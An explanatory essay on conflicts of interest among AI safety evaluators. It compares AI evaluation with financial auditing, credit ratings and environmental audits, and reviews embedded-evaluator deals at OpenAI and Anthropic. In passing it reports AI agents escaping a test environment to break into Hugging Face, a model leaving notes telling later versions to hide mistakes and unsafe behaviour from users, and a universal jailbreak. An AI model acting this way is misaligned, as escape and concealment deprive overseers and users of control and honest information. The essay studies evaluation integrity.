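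The effect may be smaller in real audits, where colleagues review the work and investors may sue. But if Moore and colleagues are right, larger penalties will help less than the calculation suggests, because people don't worry about getting caught for something they don't think they are doing. Disclosure may not help much either. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, advisers helped other people guess the value of a jar of coins, and some advisers earned more when the guesses were high. Those advisers exaggerated more when they disclosed the conflict of interest.

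Moore and colleagues also argued that the conflict persists for political reasons. Accounting firms always care about audit rules, whereas the public cares only after a scandal, so the firms can block reform or wait until attention moves on. The recent history of the PCAOB fits this explanation rather well.

### Do bigger fees make worse audits?

Studies of real fees give less clear results than the experiments. Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson found in 2002 that companies which bought more consulting from their auditor showed more signs of manipulating their reported profits. A year later, Hollis Ashbaugh, Ryan LaFond and Brian Mayhew found that this result depended heavily on how researchers measured the fees and adjusted for companies' performance. Mark DeFond and colleagues studied 1,158 financially distressed companies and found no link between consulting fees and whether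 the auditor warned that the company might fail.

Later evidence is mixed too. Raji and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which auditors did worse work for clients willing to buy other services from them in future. They also cite a study of takeover advisers, whose reports were no worse when they had a chance to sell the client something else.

The effect of consulting fees on audit quality is hard to measure, partly because the fees aren't assigned at random. A company may buy a lot of consulting because it is growing fast or in disarray, and either could affect its accounts. Consulting might also teach an auditor things about the company that improve the audit. Researchers also can't observe audit quality directly, so they rely on signs such as unusual profits.

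The results are at least compatible with the calculation. An auditor has good reason to be careful about warning of possible bankruptcy, whatever the fees, because people notice when a company fails soon after a clean report. If the auditor lets a company slightly overstate its profits, nobody may ever find out.

There is stronger evidence about the effects of letting the client choose the assessor. Drivers who can choose who tests their car's emissions favour lenient testers, and Raji and colleagues cite research showing that drivers are less likely to return to a garage that failed them. They conclude that the company under audit should ideally neither choose nor pay its auditor. They also cite a randomised trial of environmental audits in Gujarat, India, in which auditors reported more accurately when a common fund paid them.

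### Why borrowers pay for their own ratings

A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay. Ratings run from AAA, the safest, down through about twenty steps to default. John Moody began selling ratings to American investors in 1909, and for about sixty years the people who read the ratings paid for them.

In the early 1970s the rating agencies started charging the companies that issue the bonds. One common explanation is the photocopier, which let investors pass ratings on to people who hadn't paid. Another is the collapse of the Penn Central railway in 1970, which made investors nervous and borrowers keener to prove they were sound. Charging issuers solved the public-good problem, because an agency could give its ratings away and still get paid. It also meant the agencies' income came from companies that wanted high ratings.

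In a 2012 paper, John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie used this change to test whether ratings depend on who pays for them. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974, so for a few years issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P to rate the same bonds. The researchers compared the two agencies' ratings of 797 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While investors paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's on average. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the gap disappeared. The rise came in bonds with larger expected fees or weaker credit, where S&P had the most to gain from being generous.

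The comparison with Moody's is strong evidence because Moody's rated the same bonds, which controls for changes in the economy and in the bonds. But it doesn't show which ratings were more accurate. Investors might have preferred an agency that was too harsh, in which case S&P's later ratings may have been more accurate than its earlier ones. That explanation is less likely because the change was concentrated in bonds with high fees.

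### Shopping for a rating

An issuer can ask several agencies for a preliminary rating and then pay only the one that offers the highest. This practice, called ratings shopping, can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies rate a bond, and each is equally likely to rate it one step too high or one step too low, independently of the others. The chance that at least one rating is too high is seven in eight. If the issuer publishes only the highest rating, the published rating will be three-quarters of a step too high on average.

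If the agencies' mistakes are two steps either way, the published rating will be one and a half steps too high. Shopping therefore does more damage when assessors disagree more. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp made this argument in 2009 to explain why ratings of complicated mortgage securities were so inaccurate. The argument is worrying for AI evaluation, where the methods are new and two competent evaluators could easily reach different conclusions about the same model.

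Competition might make this worse by giving issuers more agencies to choose from. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn tested this in a 2011 paper. Fitch, long a distant third to Moody's and S&P, grew quickly from the late 1990s, but more in some industries than in others. Where its market share grew, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, typically by a fraction of a step. Their ratings also became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded, and worse at predicting defaults. If ratings had risen because companies were safer, the ratings should have predicted defaults as well as before.

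Other researchers dispute this. Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang found in 2015 that the link between Fitch's market share and higher ratings disappeared once they accounted for lasting differences between industries. Neil Doherty, Anastasia Kartasheva and Richard Phillips found that when S&P began competing with an established agency to rate insurance companies, it set a higher standard for the same grade than the established agency did. A newcomer may have to impress the people who read its ratings before anybody will pay for one. The effect of competition on AI evaluators' standards may depend on whether they win business by impressing insurers and officials or by pleasing developers.

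The mortgage crisis severely tested whether reputation keeps client-paid assessors honest. Moody's gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007, according to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. It later downgraded 83% of those given that rating in 2006. S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle claims over its ratings, and Moody's paid $864 million in 2017.

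Unlike Andersen, both agencies survived, and issuers still pay them. Banking and insurance rules had required or encouraged investors to rely on ratings from a few approved agencies, so issuers could hardly do without those ratings. Government approval can therefore protect an assessor from the consequences of bad work. AI assurance faces the same risk. Connecticut's pilot, for example, allows no more than five approved verifiers. If one of them missed something serious, the state might hesitate to revoke its approval because at most four others would remain.

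### Where the comparison with AI fails

Financial auditors have settled standards, such as rules on when a company may count a sale as revenue, so an investor's lawyer can show that an auditor approved something the rules forbid. AI auditing has no universally accepted standards, as Farley and Lansang (2025) point out in *AI Auditing*. An evaluator that softens a report about deception is therefore less likely to be exposed, because it can usually say, and may believe, that it made a reasonable judgement.

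Standards can also narrow what an auditor promises. Bourveau and colleagues found that audit statements in the 1930s changed from describing a company's financial position to giving an opinion on whether its accounts followed accepted principles. AI evaluators could similarly go from reporting whether a model is dangerous to certifying only that its developer followed a procedure.

DeAngelo's argument for trusting auditors paid by their clients depends on those auditors having many other clients to lose. An evaluator of frontier models has only a few clients, so each could matter as much to the whole firm as Enron did to David Duncan, the Arthur Andersen partner who led the Enron audit.

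Investors can sue auditors and can usually say how much money they lost. In the early 1930s, however, a New York court held in *Ultramares* that a lender who had relied on a careless audit couldn't sue the auditor for ordinary negligence, because the lender wasn't the auditor's client. Congress changed this for new share offerings in 1933. Someone injured by an AI model today would probably be in a similar position to that lender, with no contract with the evaluator and no law written for the case.

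A successful lawsuit can't take more than the evaluator has. If the assessor in the example were worth only $5 million, exposure could cost it no more than that, and softening the report would be profitable unless the chance of exposure was above 80%. A small evaluator could carry insurance against such claims. The insurer would then have a reason to check the evaluator's work, but the insurance would also shield the evaluator from the cost of its mistakes.

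The White House accord borrows the external auditor and the independent board committee from financial auditing, but it doesn't create an oversight body like the PCAOB. AI auditors probably need such a body more than accountants do, because they have no clear standards and face no realistic threat of lawsuits.

AI evaluators face a kind of scrutiny that Andersen didn't, because anyone with an account can test a released model, whereas nobody outside Enron could examine Fastow's partnerships. If an evaluator reports that a model refuses to help with cyberattacks, thousands of people can test that claim immediately. This makes it riskier to soften a report about a public model's behaviour. It offers much less protection for reports about models that a company uses only internally, or about how well the company monitors them.

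## How independent are AI evaluators of the companies they assess?

An evaluator that refuses fees from an AI company can still depend on it. The evaluator needs the company's permission to examine unreleased models or internal monitoring, and may need its approval for what it publishes. The evaluator's staff or donors may also have ties to the company.

### Why refusing fees isn't enough

Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute, so its budget doesn't depend on OpenAI. When the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts took six hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of forbidden request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. But the institute couldn't properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026),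 so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the safeguards worked.

Access is also worth money to a nonprofit that takes no fees, because donors like to fund evaluators that can see unreleased models. Suppose donors give an evaluator $20 million a year but would give only $12 million if it could test only public models. A harsh report that raises the chance of losing access by 25 percentage points would then cost the evaluator an expected $2 million a year. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that she was hearing worries about losing access from evaluators: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back ..."

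Developers can also control what evaluators publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company's outside assessors signed non-disclosure agreements, and that OpenAI reviewed and approved their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. It also says that OpenAI offered to pay all of them, in cash or in credits for using its models, and that some declined. Payment never depended on the results.

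The contract excerpts that OpenAI published treat the contract's terms, and anything an assessor discovers by using an unreleased model, as OpenAI's confidential information. Even an unpaid assessor who signed these terms would need OpenAI's written approval to say that they had found an unreleased model dangerous.

Some secrecy is reasonable because a report on a model's weaknesses could help attackers, and several assessors have published detailed work after a review for sensitive material. It also helps readers to know whether redactions affect a report's conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four developers, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

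### The promise of employee-like access

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. It let two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigate. They first had two days on site, then OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) The investigators had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

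The incident also persuaded evaluators that they needed to see more than finished models. Apollo Research argued in September that tests of a final model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. In a similar case, GPT-5.6 Sol started writing notes during training with instructions for later versions of itself to conceal mistakes and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Evaluators who get access only just before release may never see such notes.

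Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, might see them. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to bring in independent evaluators with the kind of access employees have. OpenAI's Sam Altman followed on 12 September by promising "employee-like access". That is broad access, because employees can usually search shared files, read internal messages and ask a colleague about something odd.

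### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the main technical contact for the outside investigators. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

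All three went public on 8 October. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, and hadn't said what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

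Wang said OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and hadn't been able to get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces the statement, which describes a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter covered. OpenAI denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. It also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It published no evidence, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

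Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Even if OpenAI's is entirely accurate, the dismissals probably made evaluators' work harder, because employees who don't know exactly what got a colleague fired will be careful about what they tell an evaluator. Balesni said some former colleagues were afraid that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outside groups, CNBC reported.

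### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The table combines the parties' announcements, as thezvi quotes them, with payment details from Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). METR will study reinforcement learning, which is training in which a model practises tasks and software rewards its successes.

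| Assessor | Question | Length | Access | Publication | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against OpenAI, and would its safeguards notice? | Four months, with six people | Training data, records and partly trained models, within an agreed scope; approved staff | Two reports, subject to redaction | Paid |
| Goodfire | What do models' internals reveal during training? | Not specified | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public | Paid |
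| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run? | Not specified | Partly trained models, test results and monitoring records from that run | Findings, subject to redaction | Unpaid, but may accept computing credits |
| Transluce | Are OpenAI's own alignment tests good enough? | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Selected models, tests and safety documents; researchers who can provide context | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI | Unpaid, but may accept computing credits |

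Apollo's part alone involves six people working for four months, or roughly 500 person-days, compared with 18 for the Hugging Face investigation if all three investigators spent all six days on site.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. OpenAI may withhold information for technical or security reasons or to protect intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it just because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, even if that includes the evidence for a conclusion. Apollo may then explain how the missing evidence affects the conclusion and readers' ability to judge it.

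Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal, which is useful because readers will at least know that there was something OpenAI wouldn't confirm. This is also an improvement on the 2025 excerpts, under which even the terms of the contract were secret.

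The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will see the full reports and can talk to the assessors directly. Its role is a little like that of a listed company's audit committee, except that an audit committee also hires and pays the auditor. OpenAI's committee can find out what the company removed from a public report, but it has no evident duty to tell anyone else.

### Does this keep Altman's promise?

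The agreements give assessors far less access than employees have. Apollo can speak only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that such conversations help evaluators find their blind spots.

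In October, METR proposed a broad survey of how a developer's models misbehave, ideally with about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions would have. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment has a narrower scope than it proposed, but METR will choose what to investigate within that scope.

None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi points out. This omission may matter more than Slack. If OpenAI promised to stop a training run whenever its monitors raised a certain alarm, the assessors might find that the monitors work well, but nobody would have the job of checking whether managers stopped the run.

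OpenAI responds that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its own researchers use. OpenAI also says assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Korbak thinks the September promise was "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wants to abandon quietly.

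Korbak is right that the contracts fall short of the promise, but a few months is a short time to figure out how outsiders can work inside a company with many trade secrets. Both parties say they intend the follow-up with Transluce to involve broader access, so it will be an early test of whether access grows.

OpenAI also has a new reason to be cautious about what becomes public. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company in the same week, calling the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A damning report could now help California in court, which makes honest assessment riskier for OpenAI as well as more valuable to the public.

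The four agreements also show that refusing payment makes little difference to an evaluator's independence. METR takes no fee, yet OpenAI decided which training run METR could study. Apollo takes a fee and is allowed to examine more things. In September, Apollo argued that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, but in November it accepted much less and called the pilot an ambitious first step. Accepting may well have been sensible, since Apollo would otherwise have had no access, but every evaluator will face the same choice between limited access and none.

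### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic is paying for embedded evaluators from Faculty, Accenture's AI business, who will test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. *An update on independent evaluators* describes the evaluators' access as "employee-like", the same term Altman used. CNBC reports that Anthropic also acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

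The fee may be a smaller problem than the companies' other business ties. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group (Anthropic, 2025). About 30,000 Accenture staff were to receive training on Claude, and the companies planned to develop products together for banks, hospitals and governments. They also agreed to invest jointly in a centre inside Accenture for designing new uses of Claude.

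Accenture therefore makes money when its clients adopt Claude. If each of those 30,000 people brought in just $1,000 of extra profit a year, Accenture would make $30 million a year from the partnership, probably far more than it could make from a small team of evaluators. A finding that Claude was unsafe would put that profit at risk. American rules forbid auditors from having this kind of direct business relationship with companies whose accounts they audit.

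Accenture does have some incentive to assess Anthropic honestly. With annual revenue of about $70 billion, it can survive losing Anthropic, and it could lose many other clients in a scandal over a dishonest assessment. Arthur Andersen was in much the same position with Enron, but the partner in charge of that account still had a lot to lose. The Faculty team would be better protected if Accenture kept the team and its pay separate from the people who sell Claude. If Anthropic's talks with METR and other nonprofits succeed, the nonprofits' findings would also provide a check on Faculty's.

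### Two disputes over benchmarks

Outsiders could examine two earlier conflicts of interest in more detail because they concerned public benchmarks. In November 2024, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems that more than 60 mathematicians helped write. The best models could then solve fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%.

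On the day OpenAI announced o3, Epoch disclosed in a revised version of its paper that OpenAI had paid for the FrontierMath benchmark. OpenAI also had most of the problems and solutions, apart from a set that Epoch held back for checking. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about this. In January 2025, Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted that Epoch should have been more open. Its contract had barred it from revealing the funding until around the time of the o3 announcement, and Besiroglu wished it had negotiated harder. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal.

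The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. This doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated, because the released model differed from the one it tested in December, and Epoch was using an updated set of problems. But it was hard to be sure that December's 25% score was fair, because OpenAI had paid for the test and could see most of the answers. The contract's secrecy did as much harm as the fee, since readers who knew about the funding could have treated the result with more caution from the start.

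The other dispute concerned LMArena, a website that ranks AI models by having visitors vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, analysed about two million of these comparisons and found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately, then publish only the best score. Meta privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

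Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if nobody cheats, just as ratings shopping inflates credit ratings. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions of a model, and chance typically shifts each score by about 10 points (one standard deviation). The highest score will then be about 20 points too high on average. New votes on the winning version would gradually remove this error, but only if the company releases that version. Meta's special version of Llama 4 ranked second, while the version it released to the public later ranked 32nd.

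Singh and colleagues also found that the big companies received much more data from LMArena. They estimated that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. In one experiment, adding LMArena data to a model's training raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. A company that gets more data can therefore do better on the test without its model improving much at anything else.

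LMArena rejected the charge of unfairness, saying that any developer could submit as many versions as it liked, that its policy on testing unreleased models was public, and that listing scores for models the public couldn't use made no sense. It also disputed some of the figures. Several members of Singh's team worked for Cohere, a smaller AI company that competes with the ones they criticised, so they also had a conflict of interest. But even if every company is free to submit many versions, reporting the best of 27 scores still inflates the result.

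LMArena depended on developers' cooperation even when it wasn't charging them for a favourable place in the ranking, because it needed them to provide models, including unreleased ones that attracted visitors. It has since become a company that sells evaluations to developers, so it now also depends on their fees.

### METR's ties to Anthropic

METR turns down AI companies' money, but it has had personal and financial links to Anthropic. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano. In 2023 Christiano was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board. METR became a separate organisation in December 2023, and Christiano left the trust in 2024.

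Evaluators and AI companies also share funders. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first major funding round in 2021 and is the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have brought money to METR. METR's donation rules don't stop a large shareholder in a company from helping to pay for an assessment of it.

METR says accurate and impartial assessment is its highest priority. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. It also argues that independent funding has been crucial to choosing its own research. These measures are reasonable, but conflicts of interest remain even when they are disclosed.

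The ties could also bias METR in either direction. An Anthropic investor might prefer a gentle report, while a donor who fears an AI catastrophe might prefer an alarming one. Tallinn has invested in Anthropic and is also well known for worrying about catastrophe. METR's conclusion that agents at four leading companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment was unflattering to Anthropic, but it might have pleased people who want more money spent on AI safety.

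Other evaluators have similar ties, because the people who understand advanced models have often worked for the companies that build them. Goodfire says its team includes founding members of OpenAI's interpretability work. Their experience is useful for examining OpenAI's models, but they might find it awkward to criticise former colleagues. Staff also move from evaluators to AI companies. Before they joined OpenAI, Balesni worked at Apollo and Korbak at the UK AI Security Institute. It makes more sense to keep people away from assessments in which they have a recent or financial interest than to ban hiring anyone with such a history, which would exclude many of the best evaluators.

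### Two attempts to set standards

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations that includes METR and Transluce, wrote AEF-1 to set minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. It gives evaluators a common way to disclose that an assessment fell short of those conditions, as SecureBio did after its rushed test of OpenAI's Astra model. It may also help evaluators negotiate better terms, because a small organisation can ask for them more easily if its competitors do too.

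But AEF-1 is voluntary, and its members need access from the developers whose terms they want to improve. If one evaluator refuses bad terms, the developer can go to another that accepts them. Disclosure can also backfire, as it did in the jar-of-coins experiment.

In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter urging developers to use evaluators that have full editorial control and that disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also wanted several groups at a time to each have as much access as the developer's own safety staff. The signatories included a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

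OpenAI's November agreements meet only part of this standard. OpenAI chose several evaluators, but gave each a different task and different access, and none can look around as freely as an employee could. Apollo controls its conclusions, but not how much of the evidence readers will see.

The demand for several groups with equal access is especially valuable. If three evaluators each have a 60% chance of finding a fault, and their chances are independent, the chance that all three miss it is only about 6%. An evaluator that softened its report would also risk embarrassment when the other two published theirs. When each evaluator examines something different, as at OpenAI, no evaluator is well placed to notice that another has missed something or been too lenient.

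### Has anyone measured the bias?

No study appears to measure whether AI evaluations become more favourable when the developer pays for them. The FrontierMath dispute shows how a conflict of interest can arise, and the LMArena dispute shows how a ranking can mislead, but neither provides a comparison of paid and unpaid evaluators.

Medicine has much better evidence on whether funding affects findings. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical research, Andreas Lundh and colleagues compared drug and device studies funded by the manufacturer with studies that weren't. Manufacturer-funded studies were 27% more likely to report that a treatment worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The reviewers concluded that differences in study quality, as usually assessed, couldn't account for this. Companies might fund more promising treatments,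 which would explain part of the difference.

A similar comparison would be difficult in AI because there are so few evaluations. If unpaid evaluators found a serious problem in 30% of models and paid ones in 20%, researchers would need about 290 evaluations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Published reports would also be a misleading sample if developers had blocked some of the most unfavorable ones.

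To test whether the prospect of future contracts influences evaluators, researchers could plant faults in a few models, give the same models to many teams, and tell half the teams that the developer was paying them and would choose whom to hire next. If those teams reported fewer of the faults than the others, or described them more gently, the prospect of future contracts would be the likely reason. The experiment wouldn't reproduce years of friendly dealings with a client, but it would be fairly cheap, and if the researchers used open models, a developer couldn't stop it by refusing access.

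## Who could pay evaluators instead of the developer?

Economists tested what happens when factories in India can no longer choose or pay their auditors. Inspectors could repeat the auditors' measurements to check which auditors had reported truthfully.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit an annual environmental audit. The factory hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times, measures the factory's air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. Before the experiment, auditors and factories said that a report could cost as little as 10,000–15,000 rupees ($200–300). That was often less than it cost to take and analyse the samples, so some auditors were presumably inventing their readings.

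*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new audit system and left 240 in the old one. For two years, each plant in the new system had to accept an auditor the researchers picked at random. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees ($900) from a central pool, while plants in the old system paid about 24,000 on average. Engineers from independent colleges made surprise visits to repeat a fifth of the readings. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

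Audits under the old system were unreliable. Auditors reported that 93% of the plants met the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements found that 59% exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, the old system's auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%.

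Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time and reported more pollution in the new one. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding auditors who were more honest, which is encouraging for a field as small as AI evaluation.

Average pollution from plants in the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This makes sense because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for the worst offenders. An honest report on an AI model may likewise change little unless somebody is prepared to act on it.

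Nobody knows how much of this was due to the change of payer, because the researchers changed who chose the auditor, who paid, how much they paid and who checked the work all at once. Checks and bonuses may have mattered in their own right. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, and auditors whose work the engineers had recently checked became more accurate even at plants in the old system. But the researchers didn't randomise either comparison. They also argue that the parts of the package depend on each other. For example, paying auditors from a central pool wouldn't stop plants from shopping for a lenient auditor if they could still choose one.

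An AI version could copy the pool and the random assignment fairly easily. The repeat visits would be harder to copy, because two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is deceptive, whereas competent engineers measuring the same chimney should get similar readings. Planting known faults in models is probably the closest substitute for them.

The experiment also leaves open how to raise the money. The pool was raised for the study, so no factory or taxpayer had to agree to a permanent charge. The fee covered only the audit and a small profit, not research into better ways of measuring pollution.

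### Five alternatives

The main alternatives to direct payment by the developer differ in who controls the money as well as where it comes from.

| Arrangement | Where the money comes from | Who chooses the assessor | What conflict remains | What research it would fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pool | Developers that agree to join | The pool's managers | Developers can leave or cut their payments | Whatever the members accept |
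| Compulsory levy | All large developers | A public body or independent board | Politicians can cut the budget or influence its use | Open research, if the law reserves money for it |
| Government contract | Taxpayers | Officials | The government may want its own AI policy or industry to look good | Open research, if the contract requires publication |
| Business users | Companies that use AI | The users or a body they set up | Users have little reason to study harm to bystanders | Mostly reliability, security and deception of users |
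| Insurance | Companies that buy cover, through their premiums | The insurer | Losses above the policy limit cost the insurer nothing | Mostly frequent accidents, perhaps in secret |

### Voluntary pools

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund that would choose and pay assessors. Leading developers would each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate this at about $10–50 million per company, similar to what a large American company pays for its financial audit. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would also decide who qualifies as an assessor, rotate assessors between companies and give them a protected way to report interference.

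An assessor paid from a pool risks much less money by criticising one company. In the earlier example, a harsh report raised the chance of losing a $10 million client by 40 percentage points, so its expected cost was $4 million. Suppose instead that ten companies contribute equally to a pool that pays the assessor the same $10 million. If the criticised company leaves and the others don't make up the difference, the assessor loses $1 million. If a harsh report raises the chance of that loss by the same 40 percentage points, its expected cost is $400,000.

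This protection is weaker when a finding embarrasses the whole industry. METR's report that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment covered four leading developers. If every member of a voluntary pool disliked a report like that, they could reduce their contributions together, and each could give its budget as the reason.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has pooled money from companies and philanthropists on a small scale through its AI Safety Fund, which the independent Meridian Institute initially managed. Koivula and Tlaie want the Forum to provide the first money for their assessment fund, perhaps by expanding the AI Safety Fund. But the AI Safety Fund started with only about $10 million, gave research grants rather than commissioning assessments of the Forum's members, and now appears to be winding down. Under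 Koivula and Tlaie's formula, a single company that spent $20 billion on AI infrastructure would pay about $10 million in one year. The Forum's record suggests that companies will pool money for research, but it isn't evidence that they will pool enough to support several large evaluators.

### What Anthropic wants, and what it does

In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) recommends funding independent evaluation with government money or pooled funding, possibly through a common industry fund, instead of having developers pay evaluators directly. Government agencies could rate evaluators on criteria such as how rigorously they explain their reasoning, then randomly assign highly rated ones to developers when the stakes are high. This combination is quite close to the Gujarat system. It would also benefit Anthropic commercially, since its competitors would have to share a cost that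 it now bears voluntarily.

For now, Anthropic pays Accenture directly. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for embedded evaluation. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, several times what Koivula and Tlaie would ask of any one company, so Anthropic could afford to contribute to a pool.

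If most of that $200 million reached Accenture as fees, the evaluation contract would be a serious conflict of interest even without their joint business selling Claude. On the day the companies announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture doesn't appear to meet that condition.

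METR covers its own costs at Anthropic. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, though it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may challenge in public. These terms are much better than those OpenAI agreed to in November.

But Anthropic still decides which evaluators get such terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after its current review, so SecureBio has a reason to please Anthropic apart from fees. A pool would remove this pressure only if it also controlled access,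 for example by requiring every member to give the same access to any assessor the pool sends.

### A levy on developers

A compulsory levy would stop companies from withdrawing their funding when they disliked a finding. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year at that rate, so a 0.1% levy would raise $68 million a year from Anthropic alone. METR recently raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, and some of that may have to last several years. A levy on Anthropic at this rate could therefore support an organisation of METR's size indefinitely.

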